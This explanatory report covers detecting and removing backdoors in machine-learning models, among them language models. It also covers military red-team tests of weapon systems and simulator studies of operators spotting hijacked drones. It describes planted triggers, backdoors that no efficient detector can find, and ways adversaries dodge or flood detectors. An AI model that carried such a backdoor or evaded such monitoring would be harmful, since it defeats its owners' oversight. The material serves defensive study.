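IARPA's TrojAI programme began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. The programme assumed a buyer who has ordered a model and wants to check it automatically before using it.

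In each round, the evaluators trained a batch of models, about half of them with backdoors. They released some of the models and said which had backdoors, so that research teams could develop detectors. The US standards institute NIST kept a second set on its own computers and ran the teams' detectors there, without a network connection or help from the teams. Many rounds had a third set to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the second set by submitting repeatedly. The evaluators made 19,264 models in all, ranging from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

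A detector received a finished model and returned the probability that the model had a backdoor. It could use clean examples of the model's inputs but was not given the trigger. The teams mainly used two approaches.

*Weight analysis* uses only the numbers inside the model. The detector computes statistics from them, such as their average and spread in each layer, and compares these with the statistics of models known to be sound or backdoored. This is fast, but it requires a good collection of such models.

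*Trigger inversion* searches for the trigger itself. The detector takes clean pictures of, for example, tanks, adds a small patch, and adjusts the patch step by step to push the model's output towards "truck". If a small patch soon makes the model misclassify nearly all the pictures, the model probably has a backdoor. The detector may have to repeat this for every ordered pair of classes, and 20 classes make 380 pairs. Models that locate several objects in one scene take even longer to check. In one round the limit was 10 minutes per model, but some existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early.

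TrojAI came to score detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The table gives results from Reese and colleagues. The middle column shows the range of the best scores in each round for trigger inversion and related methods. The right-hand column shows one team's results from weight analysis in seven of the later rounds.

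| Type of model | Trigger inversion and related methods | Weight analysis (one team) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.86–0.93 | – |
| Object detection | 0.93–0.96 | 0.75 |
| Text analysis | 0.92–0.95 | 0.95 |
| Simulated agents | 1.00 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Malware and network traffic | 0.71–0.99 | 0.72–0.99 |
| Large language models | 1.00 | – |

Object detection, which means finding and naming the objects in a scene, is the closest of these tasks to a munition's. The backdoor detectors did well on it, with AUCs above 0.9, but a weapon's owner who used one could still get mostly false alarms. An AUC of 0.92 could describe a detector that catches 84 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 16 per cent of sound ones. In a TrojAI round, where half the models had backdoors, 84 per cent of that detector's alarms would be correct. If only one model in a hundred had a backdoor, about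 5 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

### Where the detectors failed

False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A model that is bad at telling two classes apart can look backdoored, because a small patch is enough to change its answer. Models also learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and Reese and colleagues call the resulting weaknesses "natural" trojans. An alarm caused by one of these is false in the sense that nobody planted anything. But an enemy who found the shortcut could exploit it like a planted trigger, so the weapon's owner would still want to know about it.

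Many detectors also worked poorly on models unlike those they were trained on. The evaluators ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Several that did well in their own round did badly in the others, though one group's detectors generalized better with each round. Adapting their detectors from images to text took the teams a lot of extra work. A weapon's owner might have no collection of clean and backdoored models similar to the weapon's, and would have to pay someone to build one.

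Weight analysis gets harder as models grow, because a larger model has more room for a backdoor and each weight needs to change less. Comparing a model with an earlier version makes the search much easier. If an owner trusts last year's model and the supplier has only trained it further, she can look for odd behaviour in the changes alone. This will not expose a backdoor that was already in last year's model.

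The perfect score on large language models came from a test set of only 12 models, too few to tell a perfect detector from a very good one. The winning method did nearly as well on a larger set of 125, most of which the method's developers had made themselves. Reese and colleagues nevertheless call language models an unsolved problem, partly because newer triggers can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, with no fixed phrase to search for.

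The evaluators planted the backdoors in all these rounds. An adversary who has studied the detectors can make backdoors that are harder to detect, as researchers in the programme showed by building some that trigger inversion missed.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no detector can catch every backdoor. Their two main results concern different observers.

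One observer can send the model any input and read its answer, but cannot look inside. The proof that the backdoor is hidden from this observer uses a digital signature, a number that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves like a sound one unless its input carries a valid signature, so to find a single input on which the two differ, the observer would in effect have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that no program can do this in a practical amount of time, an assumption that secure software updates also rely on. An observer with unlimited time could find the backdoor by trying every possible input.

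The other observer can see everything, including the weights and the training data. For this observer, the proof covers only certain learning methods, in which the developer picks a set of random features to measure in each input and then trains the model to combine them. An adversary who controls the random numbers can plant a backdoor by choosing numbers that only look random, even if he follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data. The observer cannot efficiently distinguish the resulting model from one without a backdoor. This particular construction would no longer work if the owner provided the random numbers and could confirm that the supplier had used them.

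Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that some backdoors escape every efficient detector. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is true if detecting means catching every backdoor an adversary could build. The proofs are compatible with TrojAI's finding that detectors catch most backdoors of the kinds it tested. An owner who can inspect the model's internals also has an advantage over an observer who can only query it, since she may find the extra parts that check the signature.

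A marking on a tank is also a poor way to deliver a digital signature. A signature with one wrong digit is normally invalid, but the camera records the marking from different distances and angles, perhaps through dust, so the pixel values are never quite the same twice. To supply exact values, an adversary would have to alter the picture between the camera and the model, which Reese and colleagues think would probably not be possible against an autonomous agent. A painted trigger therefore has to work across many slightly different pictures. According to an analysis by TrojAI's team at Indiana University, this tolerance tends to make a backdoor easier to detect, because the model departs from normal behaviour on more inputs. The 2022 proofs do not show that a backdoor with a physical trigger can be hidden, although none of these points proves that it must be detectable.

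### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor, with a mathematical guarantee, without detecting it. The approach draws on random self-reducibility, in which the owner works out the answer to one question from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

A simple case shows the principle. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is always the input x multiplied by some fixed number, in arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. An enemy may have chosen x to set off a backdoor. The owner picks a random number r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

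f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

Each question on its own is completely random, so the enemy cannot trigger the backdoor by choosing x. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of all inputs, each subtraction is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time. The owner can do the subtraction five times, with new random numbers each time, and take the majority answer, which will be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

The method needs no access to the model's weights, so it can work even on backdoors that nobody can detect. But it depends on a known pattern in the correct answers, and nobody knows such a pattern for tanks and trucks. Adding random numbers to a picture of a tank produces a meaningless image, and the model's answer to that image would not help identify the tank.

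For recognition models, engineers have to rely on methods without such a guarantee. They can retrain the model on clean pictures, remove suspicious parts of the network, or add a filter that rejects or corrects doubtful inputs. TrojAI scored these repairs by a figure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in the trigger's success rate ÷ success rate before) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 95 to 19 per cent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The enemy's marking would still hide about one in five of the tanks that carry it, and the munition would make nearly twice as many mistakes on everything else.

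In the image round, removing weights alone scored 0.52, while a method from the research institute SRI scored at least 0.94. SRI's method compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrects it where necessary. The trigger still worked about 7 per cent of the time. In a separate test, reference pictures from a different setting raised the trigger's success rate from 18 to 29 per cent, which matters for a munition that may fly over unfamiliar terrain.

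Language models were harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, while an entry named after NIST's example code scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models and sometimes made them better at recognising the trigger. Repair may make a sound model less accurate for no benefit, so an owner who repairs models without first checking them for backdoors risks that loss of accuracy each time.

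### Models that choose actions

Some robots use a single model that takes in camera pictures and a written instruction and directly produces movements. None of TrojAI's rounds used such a model, but some of TrojAI's work is relevant to these models.

In one round, a simulated vehicle used laser ranging to steer towards a green target and away from a red obstacle. The trigger was a set pattern of movement by other objects in the scene, which stood for bystanders. When they flanked or followed the backdoored vehicle in that pattern, it headed for the obstacle instead. An enemy could produce a trigger like this without touching the vehicle or its sensors, and testers would be unlikely to produce it by accident.

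Detectors did very well in two simpler rounds, in which an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. SRI's team measured how small changes in what an agent saw affected its choices. In the example Reese and colleagues illustrate, a sound agent's calculations weighed against moving into the lava, but a backdoored agent's did not, even with no trigger present. These networks were small, and the harmful action was obvious in advance. A robot that handles many tasks has far more ways to do harm, so it would be harder to know what to look for.

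A trigger can also have two parts, one in the picture and one in the text, and work only when both are present. SRI's researchers studied such triggers in models that answer questions about pictures, and raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 by searching for both parts together. A robot that acts on pictures and instructions could have the same kind of backdoor, and a search of its pictures alone might miss it.

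### Testing battlefield AI

TrojAI's rounds used models that the evaluators had made or altered for the purpose. DARPA points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model, so the results may not carry over to military operations. In March 2025 it invited proposals for a programme called SABER to find out whether they do, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). The article lists data poisoning among the threats.

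ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reports that SABER is to set up an AI red team, meant as an example for others and equipped to attack autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could soon enter service. The program concentrates on models that classify their inputs and excludes language models and other large general-purpose models. It also counts tampering with the software that runs a model as a valid attack, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

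A red team of this kind could put a backdoor into a copy of a weapon's model, then measure how often a painted marking triggers it at different distances and in bad weather, and whether the operators notice. Searching a supplier's model for an unknown backdoor is much harder, because the red team would have to guess the trigger, as TrojAI's detectors did, and testing each guess in the field would take a flight.

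## How US weapon testers took control without being noticed

DARPA's SABER red team is meant to attack AI models, but US military test teams have been attacking the terminals, networks and software of weapon systems for years. Some of their reports record whether the people using the weapon noticed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed reports of tests between 2012 and 2017. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) concludes that testers using fairly simple tools took control of weapons under development and mostly went undetected.

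### How GAO did its review

GAO's auditors read test reports on selected weapons from each service, including aircraft and ships, but did no testing of their own. They also interviewed officials from the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine programme offices, which manage the development of particular weapons. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had weaknesses serious enough to threaten a mission.

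The Pentagon classifies such weaknesses, so GAO named no weapons and left out details that might identify them. Few of the systems tested are likely to have been autonomous weapons, because major programmes include aircraft, ships, combat vehicles, radios and satellites, and most of those in development at the time had people at the controls.

The review also cannot show how often operators miss an intruder. GAO describes individual cases or says that "multiple" reports found the same thing, and it did not choose its nine programme offices as a representative sample. Developers may have fixed some of the weaknesses before the weapons entered service.

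### What the operators missed

Testers often got into weapon systems easily. A two-person team gained access to one system in an hour and full control in a day. Some systems ran commercial software that still had its default passwords, which the testers looked up on the internet. Other systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access to it.

One team then worked for several weeks without anyone detecting it. Another was deliberately "noisy", making no attempt to hide, and still nobody noticed. (Swire (2018), in *Summary*, treats these as a single test, but GAO lists them separately.)

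In other tests, software designed to spot intruders correctly flagged the testers' activity, but the users did not know it had. On one system, the warning was always red, and the operators had seen so many warnings that they no longer reacted to them.

Several systems logged the intruders, but the operators did not read the logs, and one system had no written procedure for reading them. An owner might still use such logs to investigate afterwards, as with the flight records that ARI produces. But several teams were able to change or delete data on the systems they entered, and an adversary who can do that may be able to alter the logs too.

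One team restarted a system, which briefly prevented it from carrying out its mission. The operators said they had not suspected an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

In perhaps the most worrying case for the owner of an autonomous weapon, the testers took over the operators' terminals. They could see the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. They disrupted it and watched how the operators responded. A different team made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Stuxnet's designers had to decide in advance what the staff at Natanz would see, but an adversary who can watch an operator's screen can see her open a diagnostic page and stop what he is doing before she finds anything.

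This kind of access also makes human observation weaker evidence. An operator who compares the munition's camera view with a map relies on her terminal to show both correctly. Even a radio call from troops helps only if it does not pass through the same terminal.

Operators who knew about an attack could not always deal with it. When operators missed an attack, the testers told them about it to assess their response as well. In one test, the operators spotted the intrusion themselves and tried to block it, but the testers easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system. A munition in flight may run out of power before such help arrives.

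### Why an unreliable system hides a takeover

The operators who took the forced restart for an ordinary crash made a reasonable mistake. Their system often crashed for no known reason, so another crash was weak evidence of an attack. A takeover is harder to notice in an unreliable system because users already have an innocent explanation for odd behaviour.

The odds formula used earlier for health messages shows how much reliability matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adversary has taken over one system in a thousand and that the takeover always causes a crash during the mission. If a sound system crashes on one mission in a thousand, an operator who sees a crash should put the chance of a takeover at about 50 per cent. If a sound system crashes on one mission in five, the chance is only about 0.5 per cent. The operator of the less reliable system is therefore right to suspect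 a software fault first, which an adversary can exploit.

An attacker can also choose effects that resemble the system's usual faults, as the attackers at Natanz seem to have done with centrifuges that often broke anyway. If a drone's video link regularly freezes, for example, he could freeze the video when he needs to hide something.

Making a weapon more reliable therefore also makes a takeover easier to notice. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), rates whether weapons are "operationally suitable", which depends partly on their reliability. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), only 3 of the 13 systems that it could rate that year were suitable. The other ten fell short on reliability, availability, safety or training. Over the previous nine years, 77 of 159 systems were suitable.

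### What an alarm means when takeovers are rare

The warning that was always red was useless as a detector. But even a very good detector, as noted earlier, produces mostly false alarms when takeovers are rare. Here is a fuller illustration, again with invented figures. An adversary has compromised 1 sortie (a single flight by one aircraft) in 1,000. The detector catches 99 per cent of the compromised sorties and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Over 100,000 sorties, the results would be:

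| | Compromised | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 1,998 | 2,097 |
| No alarm | 1 | 97,902 | 97,903 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

An operator who sees an alarm wants to know how many of the alarms are real:

chance of takeover after an alarm = 99 ÷ 2,097 ≈ 4.7%

There are about twenty false alarms for every real one, because sound sorties vastly outnumber compromised ones. The 99 per cent figure is the share of compromised sorties that the detector catches, not the chance that an alarm is right.

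An alarm still raises the chance of a takeover from 0.1 to 4.7 per cent. When the detector stays silent, only about one sortie in 98,000 is compromised, provided the adversary has not found a way to avoid setting it off.

The difficulty is keeping operators interested in an alarm that is nearly always false. In this example, there is a 62 per cent chance that the first ten alarms an operator sees will all be false, and a 38 per cent chance that the first twenty will be. She may have to interrupt a mission to check each one. People who see many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. If the operators end up investigating only one alarm in four, they will catch about 25 per cent of takeovers, even though the detector still flags 99 per cent. A laboratory test of the detector alone would not reveal this loss. (Researchers have studied how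 operators become suspicious in experiments with hijacked vehicles.)

The most obvious remedy is to reduce the false alarm rate. For about half of all alarms to be correct, the designers would have to cut it from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. With the same sensors, that usually means raising the threshold and missing more takeovers.

A second check may have fewer drawbacks. Suppose every alarm triggers another test with the same error rates, such as a comparison with a friendly radar track. If both tests flag the sortie and their errors are independent, the chance of a takeover rises to 71 per cent. If the same radio interference can set off both, the second test adds much less evidence.

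As with the backdoor detectors, the chance that an alarm is real depends partly on how common takeovers are, which nobody knows precisely. If intelligence suggested that an adversary had compromised one sortie in twenty, a single alarm from the original detector would mean a 72 per cent chance of takeover. How high that chance must be before a commander acts depends on what she would lose by acting on a false alarm or ignoring a real takeover.

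### How an adversary gains from false alarms

An adversary who knows about the detector may set it off on purpose. He doesn't need to control a weapon to do this. Interference that looks suspicious may be enough, even if it does no other harm.

Suppose the adversary raises the false alarm rate in the example from 2 to 10 per cent. The number of alarms over 100,000 sorties rises from about 2,100 to about 10,100, and the chance that any one of them is real falls below 1 per cent. If the owner recalls every munition that the detector flags, the adversary has stopped a tenth of the sound sorties without taking over any munition. If the operators start ignoring the alarms, he can take over a munition with less risk that anyone will respond. He also gains if the owner raises the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms.

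The owner can defend against this to some extent by having an engineer look at the alarms from all its weapons together. A sudden rise across many weapons suggests a common cause, and the engineer may find interference that no operator could identify from her own screen. An adversary could make the rise harder to see by increasing the alarms slowly over several months, so that operators come to accept them as normal.

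### Whether the tests were realistic

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. They pointed to lists of the protections they had installed, but the test teams had routinely defeated protections that developers had set up badly.

Officials whose systems had failed tests questioned whether the tests were realistic. Some objected that the testers had more information about the system and more access to it than a real adversary would. Others complained that the programme office was finding the weak points for the testers, because the testers had asked for details of the design.

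The test organisations and the NSA rejected this. They replied that a real adversary has far more time and money, and that the extra information and access help a test team imitate a moderate or advanced one. Pentagon officials said that most assessments last a few days to a few weeks, and that one team had only 41 hours with the system. An adversary could spend months or years on it.

The testers have the stronger case. Inside information may explain some of the fast break-ins, but not why default passwords worked. It also has little bearing on whether the operators noticed anything. Knowing the design might help a careful intruder hide, but the "noisy" team was not trying to hide, and all the operators could see the forced restart.

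The tests were also less demanding in several ways. The testers generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and the tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts. In some cases the testers could not attack a contractor's network or had to simulate the weapon's links to other systems. The testers looked for the easiest way in and did not try to find every weakness.

Programme offices had also left known weaknesses unfixed. One test team found that developers had fixed only 1 of the 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and it used the same weaknesses to take control again. Programme officials said they had found a solution but had not implemented it, and blamed contractor error.

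### What has changed since 2018

The Pentagon began to improve its rules before GAO's review. Between 2014 and 2018 it issued or updated at least 15 cybersecurity policies and guides, but GAO thought it was too early to tell whether they were working. According to *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, the Defense Department (which now also calls itself the Department of War) requires cybersecurity testing during the development of all its systems, including prototypes that are not yet part of a formal programme.

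In an earlier annual summary, DOT&E noted that its red teams were struggling more often to break into networks or keep their access. But it estimated that these improvements in defence were not outpacing the growing abilities of likely adversaries. In its *Cyber Assessments* for the 2019 financial year, DOT&E warned of a widening gap between its red teams and the attackers hostile states could send. A weapon that keeps out a red team may therefore still be vulnerable to a hostile state.

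DOT&E's later reports also describe both progress and weakness. In 2022 DOT&E advised the military to assume that adversaries had already breached its networks, and stressed the value of well-trained defenders. In 2023 it reported that many commands were making their exercises more realistic, but that fairly simple attacks by radio had critically disrupted missions.

The latest annual report shows a higher share of survivable systems, but the rise may be due to chance or to the mix of systems, which changes from year to year. In the 2025 financial year, DOT&E rated 6 of 12 systems as survivable, meaning broadly that they could withstand the threats they were likely to meet. Over the previous nine years it had given that rating to 40 of 132, or 30 per cent. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, a group of twelve would include six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. Of the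 other six systems in 2025, DOT&E rated four as not survivable and two as partly survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses.

A survivability rating also does not show whether operators can tell that somebody has taken over their system. A weapon could earn a good rating by keeping the testers out, leaving its operators no takeover to notice. Some of the limits GAO described also remain. DOT&E's list of shortcomings in recent tests includes networks and subsystems that were off limits to cyber testers.

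DOT&E has had fewer people to do this work since May 2025, when the Secretary of Defense ordered a reorganisation. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) that cites GAO. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Some of the programmes it no longer oversees had finished testing, merged or ended, so the drop does not mean that 92 weapons lost oversight they needed.

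GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the staff cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. Staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more programmes, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals. According to Military Times, GAO warned that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Operators may not learn about even the documented ones, because GAO found in 2018 that some did not have the security clearance to read about their systems' weaknesses or the threats to them.

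## Experiments with operators whose vehicles were hijacked

GAO's auditors learned that operators often missed a takeover, but they could not tell from their review how operators weigh the evidence. Three American research groups have studied this in simulators, where the experimenters know exactly when each attack begins and can send false alarms. At Duke University, people checked drones whose reported position might be false. At Arizona State University, teams worked with an artificial pilot that an attacker took over. At the University of Virginia, Air Force officers supervised a ground vehicle with help from an automatic attack detector.

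### Checking a drone against the map

If an attacker has spoofed a drone's satellite receiver, the map shows the drone in the wrong place, but the camera still shows the ground beneath its true position. The Duke group wanted to know whether an operator with other work to do could spot the difference. Its 36 participants, aged 19 to 34, each supervised several simulated drones alone. Their main job was to send the drones to targets and count the road junctions visible on camera at each one, while steering around hazard areas that appeared and vanished at random.

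From time to time a message warned that an attacker might have hijacked one of the drones. The participant then compared that drone's camera picture with its position on the map, and either took control and sent the drone home or dismissed the warning. Each participant did two 18-minute sessions, an easier one with three drones and six warnings and a harder one with six drones and nine warnings. Seven of the fifteen warnings were false.

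Participants recognised 78 per cent of the real attacks and 84 per cent of the false alarms. They kept relying on the other 22 per cent of hijacked drones, and sent home the other 16 per cent of sound drones that the system had flagged. Twelve participants permanently lost at least one drone. These are respectable results for people who had only a tutorial and one practice session.

The heavier workload did not significantly change how well people judged the warnings, but average damage from the hazard areas rose from 9.6 to 31.4 points. People seem to have kept checking the warnings but steered less carefully. Those who took longer over a warning were more often wrong, and the researchers suggest that it is better to decide early. The slower participants may also have found the task harder, in which case hurrying them would not help.

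Participants with more video game experience tended to show better judgement, though the evidence is limited. Only two participants played daily, and both judged every warning correctly. Seven of the twelve people who lost drones had no gaming experience, but half of all participants had little such experience.

Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, analysed the participants' 641 checks. Participants compared road patterns in 59 per cent of the checks, looked at terrain such as a coastline in 24 per cent, and looked for a distinctive building in 17 per cent. Road patterns had the lowest error rate, 15 per cent, against 20 per cent for terrain and 19 per cent for buildings. With this many checks, differences that large would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if all three methods worked equally well. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019),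 in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, used a statistical model to infer the participants' strategies from the sequence of their actions. They found two dominant strategies and no significant difference in how often each gave the right answer.

The experiment tested whether people can check a drone after a warning, which is easier than noticing on their own that it needs checking. Each attack turned the drone at least 30 degrees off its heading, and a warning followed within 10 to 20 seconds. A slow drift like the yacht's would have been much harder to see. Duke University says its simulator can also stage stealthy attacks and add noise and delay to the video, so later experiments could cover these cases.

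An operator's check could serve as the second test recommended for alarms in the last section. In that section's example, 99 of 2,097 alarms were real. If operators checked every alarm and made errors at the Duke rates, they would send home about 77 compromised drones and 320 sound ones, and leave 22 compromised drones in the air. About 19 per cent of the drones sent home would be compromised, compared with 4.7 per cent of those that set off the alarm. Real operators might do worse, because more than half of the Duke warnings were real, and someone who has just dismissed twenty false ones may check the next one less carefully.

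### Deciding when to ask the operator

Each check takes time, and a check over a featureless suburb may give the operator no information. Elfar and colleagues therefore designed a planner that chooses the drone's route and when to request a check. They modelled the mission as a game between the drone and an attacker on a map divided into squares.

The drone moves one square at a time in any of eight directions. The attacker can turn each move by at most 45 degrees, because a larger shift might set off an automatic detector. If the drone tries to fly north, for example, the attacker can send it north-east or north-west instead. After six attempted moves north on an open map, the drone could be up to six squares to either side of its reported position, which gives 13 possible positions.

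The planner cannot observe the attacker's moves, so its plan must not depend on them. Elfar and colleagues solved this with a *delayed-action game*, in which the drone makes all its moves up to the next check before the attacker makes any. The planner then searches for the route and timing with the best chance of avoiding hazards and getting a correct answer from the operator, whatever the attacker does.

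The chance of a correct answer depends on whether the operator could confuse the place on the map with the place on camera. To estimate how easily two places could be confused, the researchers showed each person 100 pairs of locations, asked how similar the two in each pair looked, and trained a model on the ratings. The planner can then prefer a route where every place the attacker could have reached looks different from the place the map would show.

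On a test map of 100 squares, the guaranteed chance of a correct check fell as the drone flew further between checks. Checking very often also has a drawback. In the first stretch of the route, a check after six moves needed a shorter detour than one slightly earlier or later. The planner could guarantee some chance of reaching the target against the worst possible attack only if the operator made more than four checks.

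Elfar and colleagues then asked people to compare pictures of the places a hijacked drone might reach on the shortest route with pictures of those it might reach on the planner's safer route. A group with enough time found the places on the safer route harder to mistake for the target. A group under time pressure showed no clear preference, and said afterwards that they had not had time to look at both pictures. The planner's advice may therefore help operators less when they are short of time.

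The model also assumes that skill, workload and earlier checks don't affect the operator's answers, and that the attacker does not attack during the first stretch of the flight. Building the model for eight moves took a desktop computer about an hour and a half, so an operator who changed the route in flight would have to do without a new plan or accept a shorter one.

### A pilot that denies where it is going

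In an experiment at Arizona State, the attacker took over a member of the team. McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, put 44 students into 22 pairs. In each pair, one student navigated and supplied the flight plan, and the other photographed targets. The students believed that a computer program was flying their simulated drone, but the pilot was a trained experimenter in another room who kept to the limited vocabulary of such a program. All three communicated by typed messages.

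The teams flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes each, in two sessions a week or two apart. The researchers staged several failures, in which a screen lost its information, or the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team needed. They staged the hijack once, in the last ten minutes of the last mission. The pilot flew towards a waypoint in enemy territory and denied that this was the destination. To recover, one of the students had to notice the course and report it, which ended the mission.

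This should have been fairly easy, because the experimenters had pointed out that waypoint to the navigator during training and explained what to do if the drone headed for it. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), a summary of the group's experiments, reports that the teams nevertheless did poorly against the hijack. It lists 20 teams in this experiment but does not give the number that recovered. The teams did better against the other failures. As they practiced, they overcame more of the screen failures but fewer of the failures in which the pilot misunderstood them.

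The summary contrasts a strong team with a weak one. The strong team sent more messages during all three kinds of failure and overcame each of them, including the hijack. The weak team also sent more messages when a screen failed, and solved that problem, but communicated less during the other two failures. Its navigator took no part when the pilot misunderstood a message. During the hijack, its photographer either did not anticipate what the others needed to know or was unaware that anything was wrong.

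This comparison does not show that teams should talk more, because it covers only two teams, and a team that has noticed a wrong course has more to write about. The researchers also measured how repetitive each team's pattern of messages was, from 0 to 100 per cent. The strong team scored 48 and the weak one 54. The summary calls the strong team's communication more rigid, although by its own measure a lower score means less rigid. Its more general conclusion is that flexible teams overcame more failures.

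The pilot's denial may have persuaded some students to ignore what they could see, but the experiment cannot confirm this because no team faced a hijack without a denial. The last mission was also the busiest and came at the end of a session of about seven hours. Any of these could explain why teams missed a hazard their navigators knew about.

An earlier Arizona State experiment suggests that people work differently with a pilot they believe to be a machine. All twenty teams had a human pilot, but the researchers told half of the teams that the pilot was a program. Those teams liked the pilot more and felt less burdened, but they also planned less with the pilot and were less efficient at photographing targets.

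### Trust and suspicion

The researchers distinguish suspicion from a lack of trust. McNeese and colleagues define trust as confidence in another's words, actions and decisions, together with a willingness to act on them. They say it depends on whether a teammate can do the job, keeps to acceptable rules and shares the team's aims. Gay's *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems* draws on a theory in which the critical element of suspicion is perceived malicious intent. A suspicious operator is unsure what is happening, thinks somebody may be causing it on purpose, and looks for an explanation.

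An operator may have little trust in an old drone with a faulty camera without suspecting anyone of tampering with it, and she will probably rely on it less. She may also have great confidence in a drone's design and record and still suspect that an enemy is steering it when it turns towards the wrong valley. That suspicion gives her reason to investigate before she decides anything. Suspicion is more useful than low trust for detecting a takeover, because it can arise while the drone's record is still perfect.

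Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, tested what makes operators suspicious. Each of 32 Air Force officers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle through eight simulated missions, with an automatic detector called a Sentinel to warn of cyber-attacks. In some missions the Sentinel missed an attack, and in others it warned of an attack that had not happened.

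An alert alone did not make the officers more suspicious, but an alert combined with a real attack did. Gay's explanation is that an alert prompts an operator to look more widely, and what the operator finds may then raise suspicion. This is roughly how an owner would want an operator to treat an alert. When the alert was false, 95.3 per cent of the officers' responses were highly desirable.

The officers did much worse when an attack came without an alert. They grew more suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond and disagreed about what to do. Gay and colleagues classed 21.9 per cent of these responses as over-reliance on the system and 17.2 per cent as less desirable. Those percentages correspond to 14 and 11 of 64 responses, assuming that 32 officers each responded in two missions. On the same assumption, only 3 of 64 responses to a false alert fell short.

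Greater suspicion among the officers was also associated with poorer performance, measured by response quality and time. The difficulty of the situation could explain both, without suspicion causing the poorer performance, because an attack with no alert is more suspicious and harder to deal with than an ordinary mission. However, Gay's dissertation reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time. Read literally, that would mean that more suspicious officers responded faster, which is hard to reconcile with the slow responses to attacks without an alert.

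### Relying on the wrong machine, or abandoning the right one

When a hijack is possible, an operator may trust too much and keep relying on a compromised vehicle, or trust too little and give up a sound one. After a warning, the Duke participants made these errors at similar rates, 22 and 16 per cent respectively. The Air Force officers made the first error far more often than the second, although the comparison is loose because they relied on the compromised vehicle in missions where nothing had warned them. Gay and colleagues note that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems.

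Misplaced trust can also do harm before anyone decides whether to keep or abandon a machine. The University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* (2019) explains that people who trust a machine too much leave it unattended for too long, while those who trust it too little watch it so much that their other tasks suffer. An operator of six drones who keeps watching one that has not been hijacked may miss the hijack of another.

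An operator may also have options that fall between full reliance and abandonment. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes the Virginia group's next experiment, in which a drone searches for wounded troops. The attacker alters the drone's waypoints and may falsify the operator's display at the same time. When the Sentinel, which runs on a separate computer, detects an attack, it alerts the operator and offers several remedies. She can reload the original flight plan, switch to manual guidance, land the drone or call in another from home, or she can ignore the alert. For some of the remedies, the Sentinel estimates how long the recovery will take and how well the drone will work afterwards, with a margin of error.

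The plan had twelve scenarios, three for each combination of attack or no attack with alert or no alert. The operator would therefore face false alerts as often as real ones, and could not assume that no alert meant no attack. The group had already found that operators without dedicated preparation did not respond to a detected attack in time or choose remedies reliably. These operators did not know what such attacks could do, how well the remedies worked, or that an adversary might respond to a remedy almost immediately.

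### Whether trust comes back

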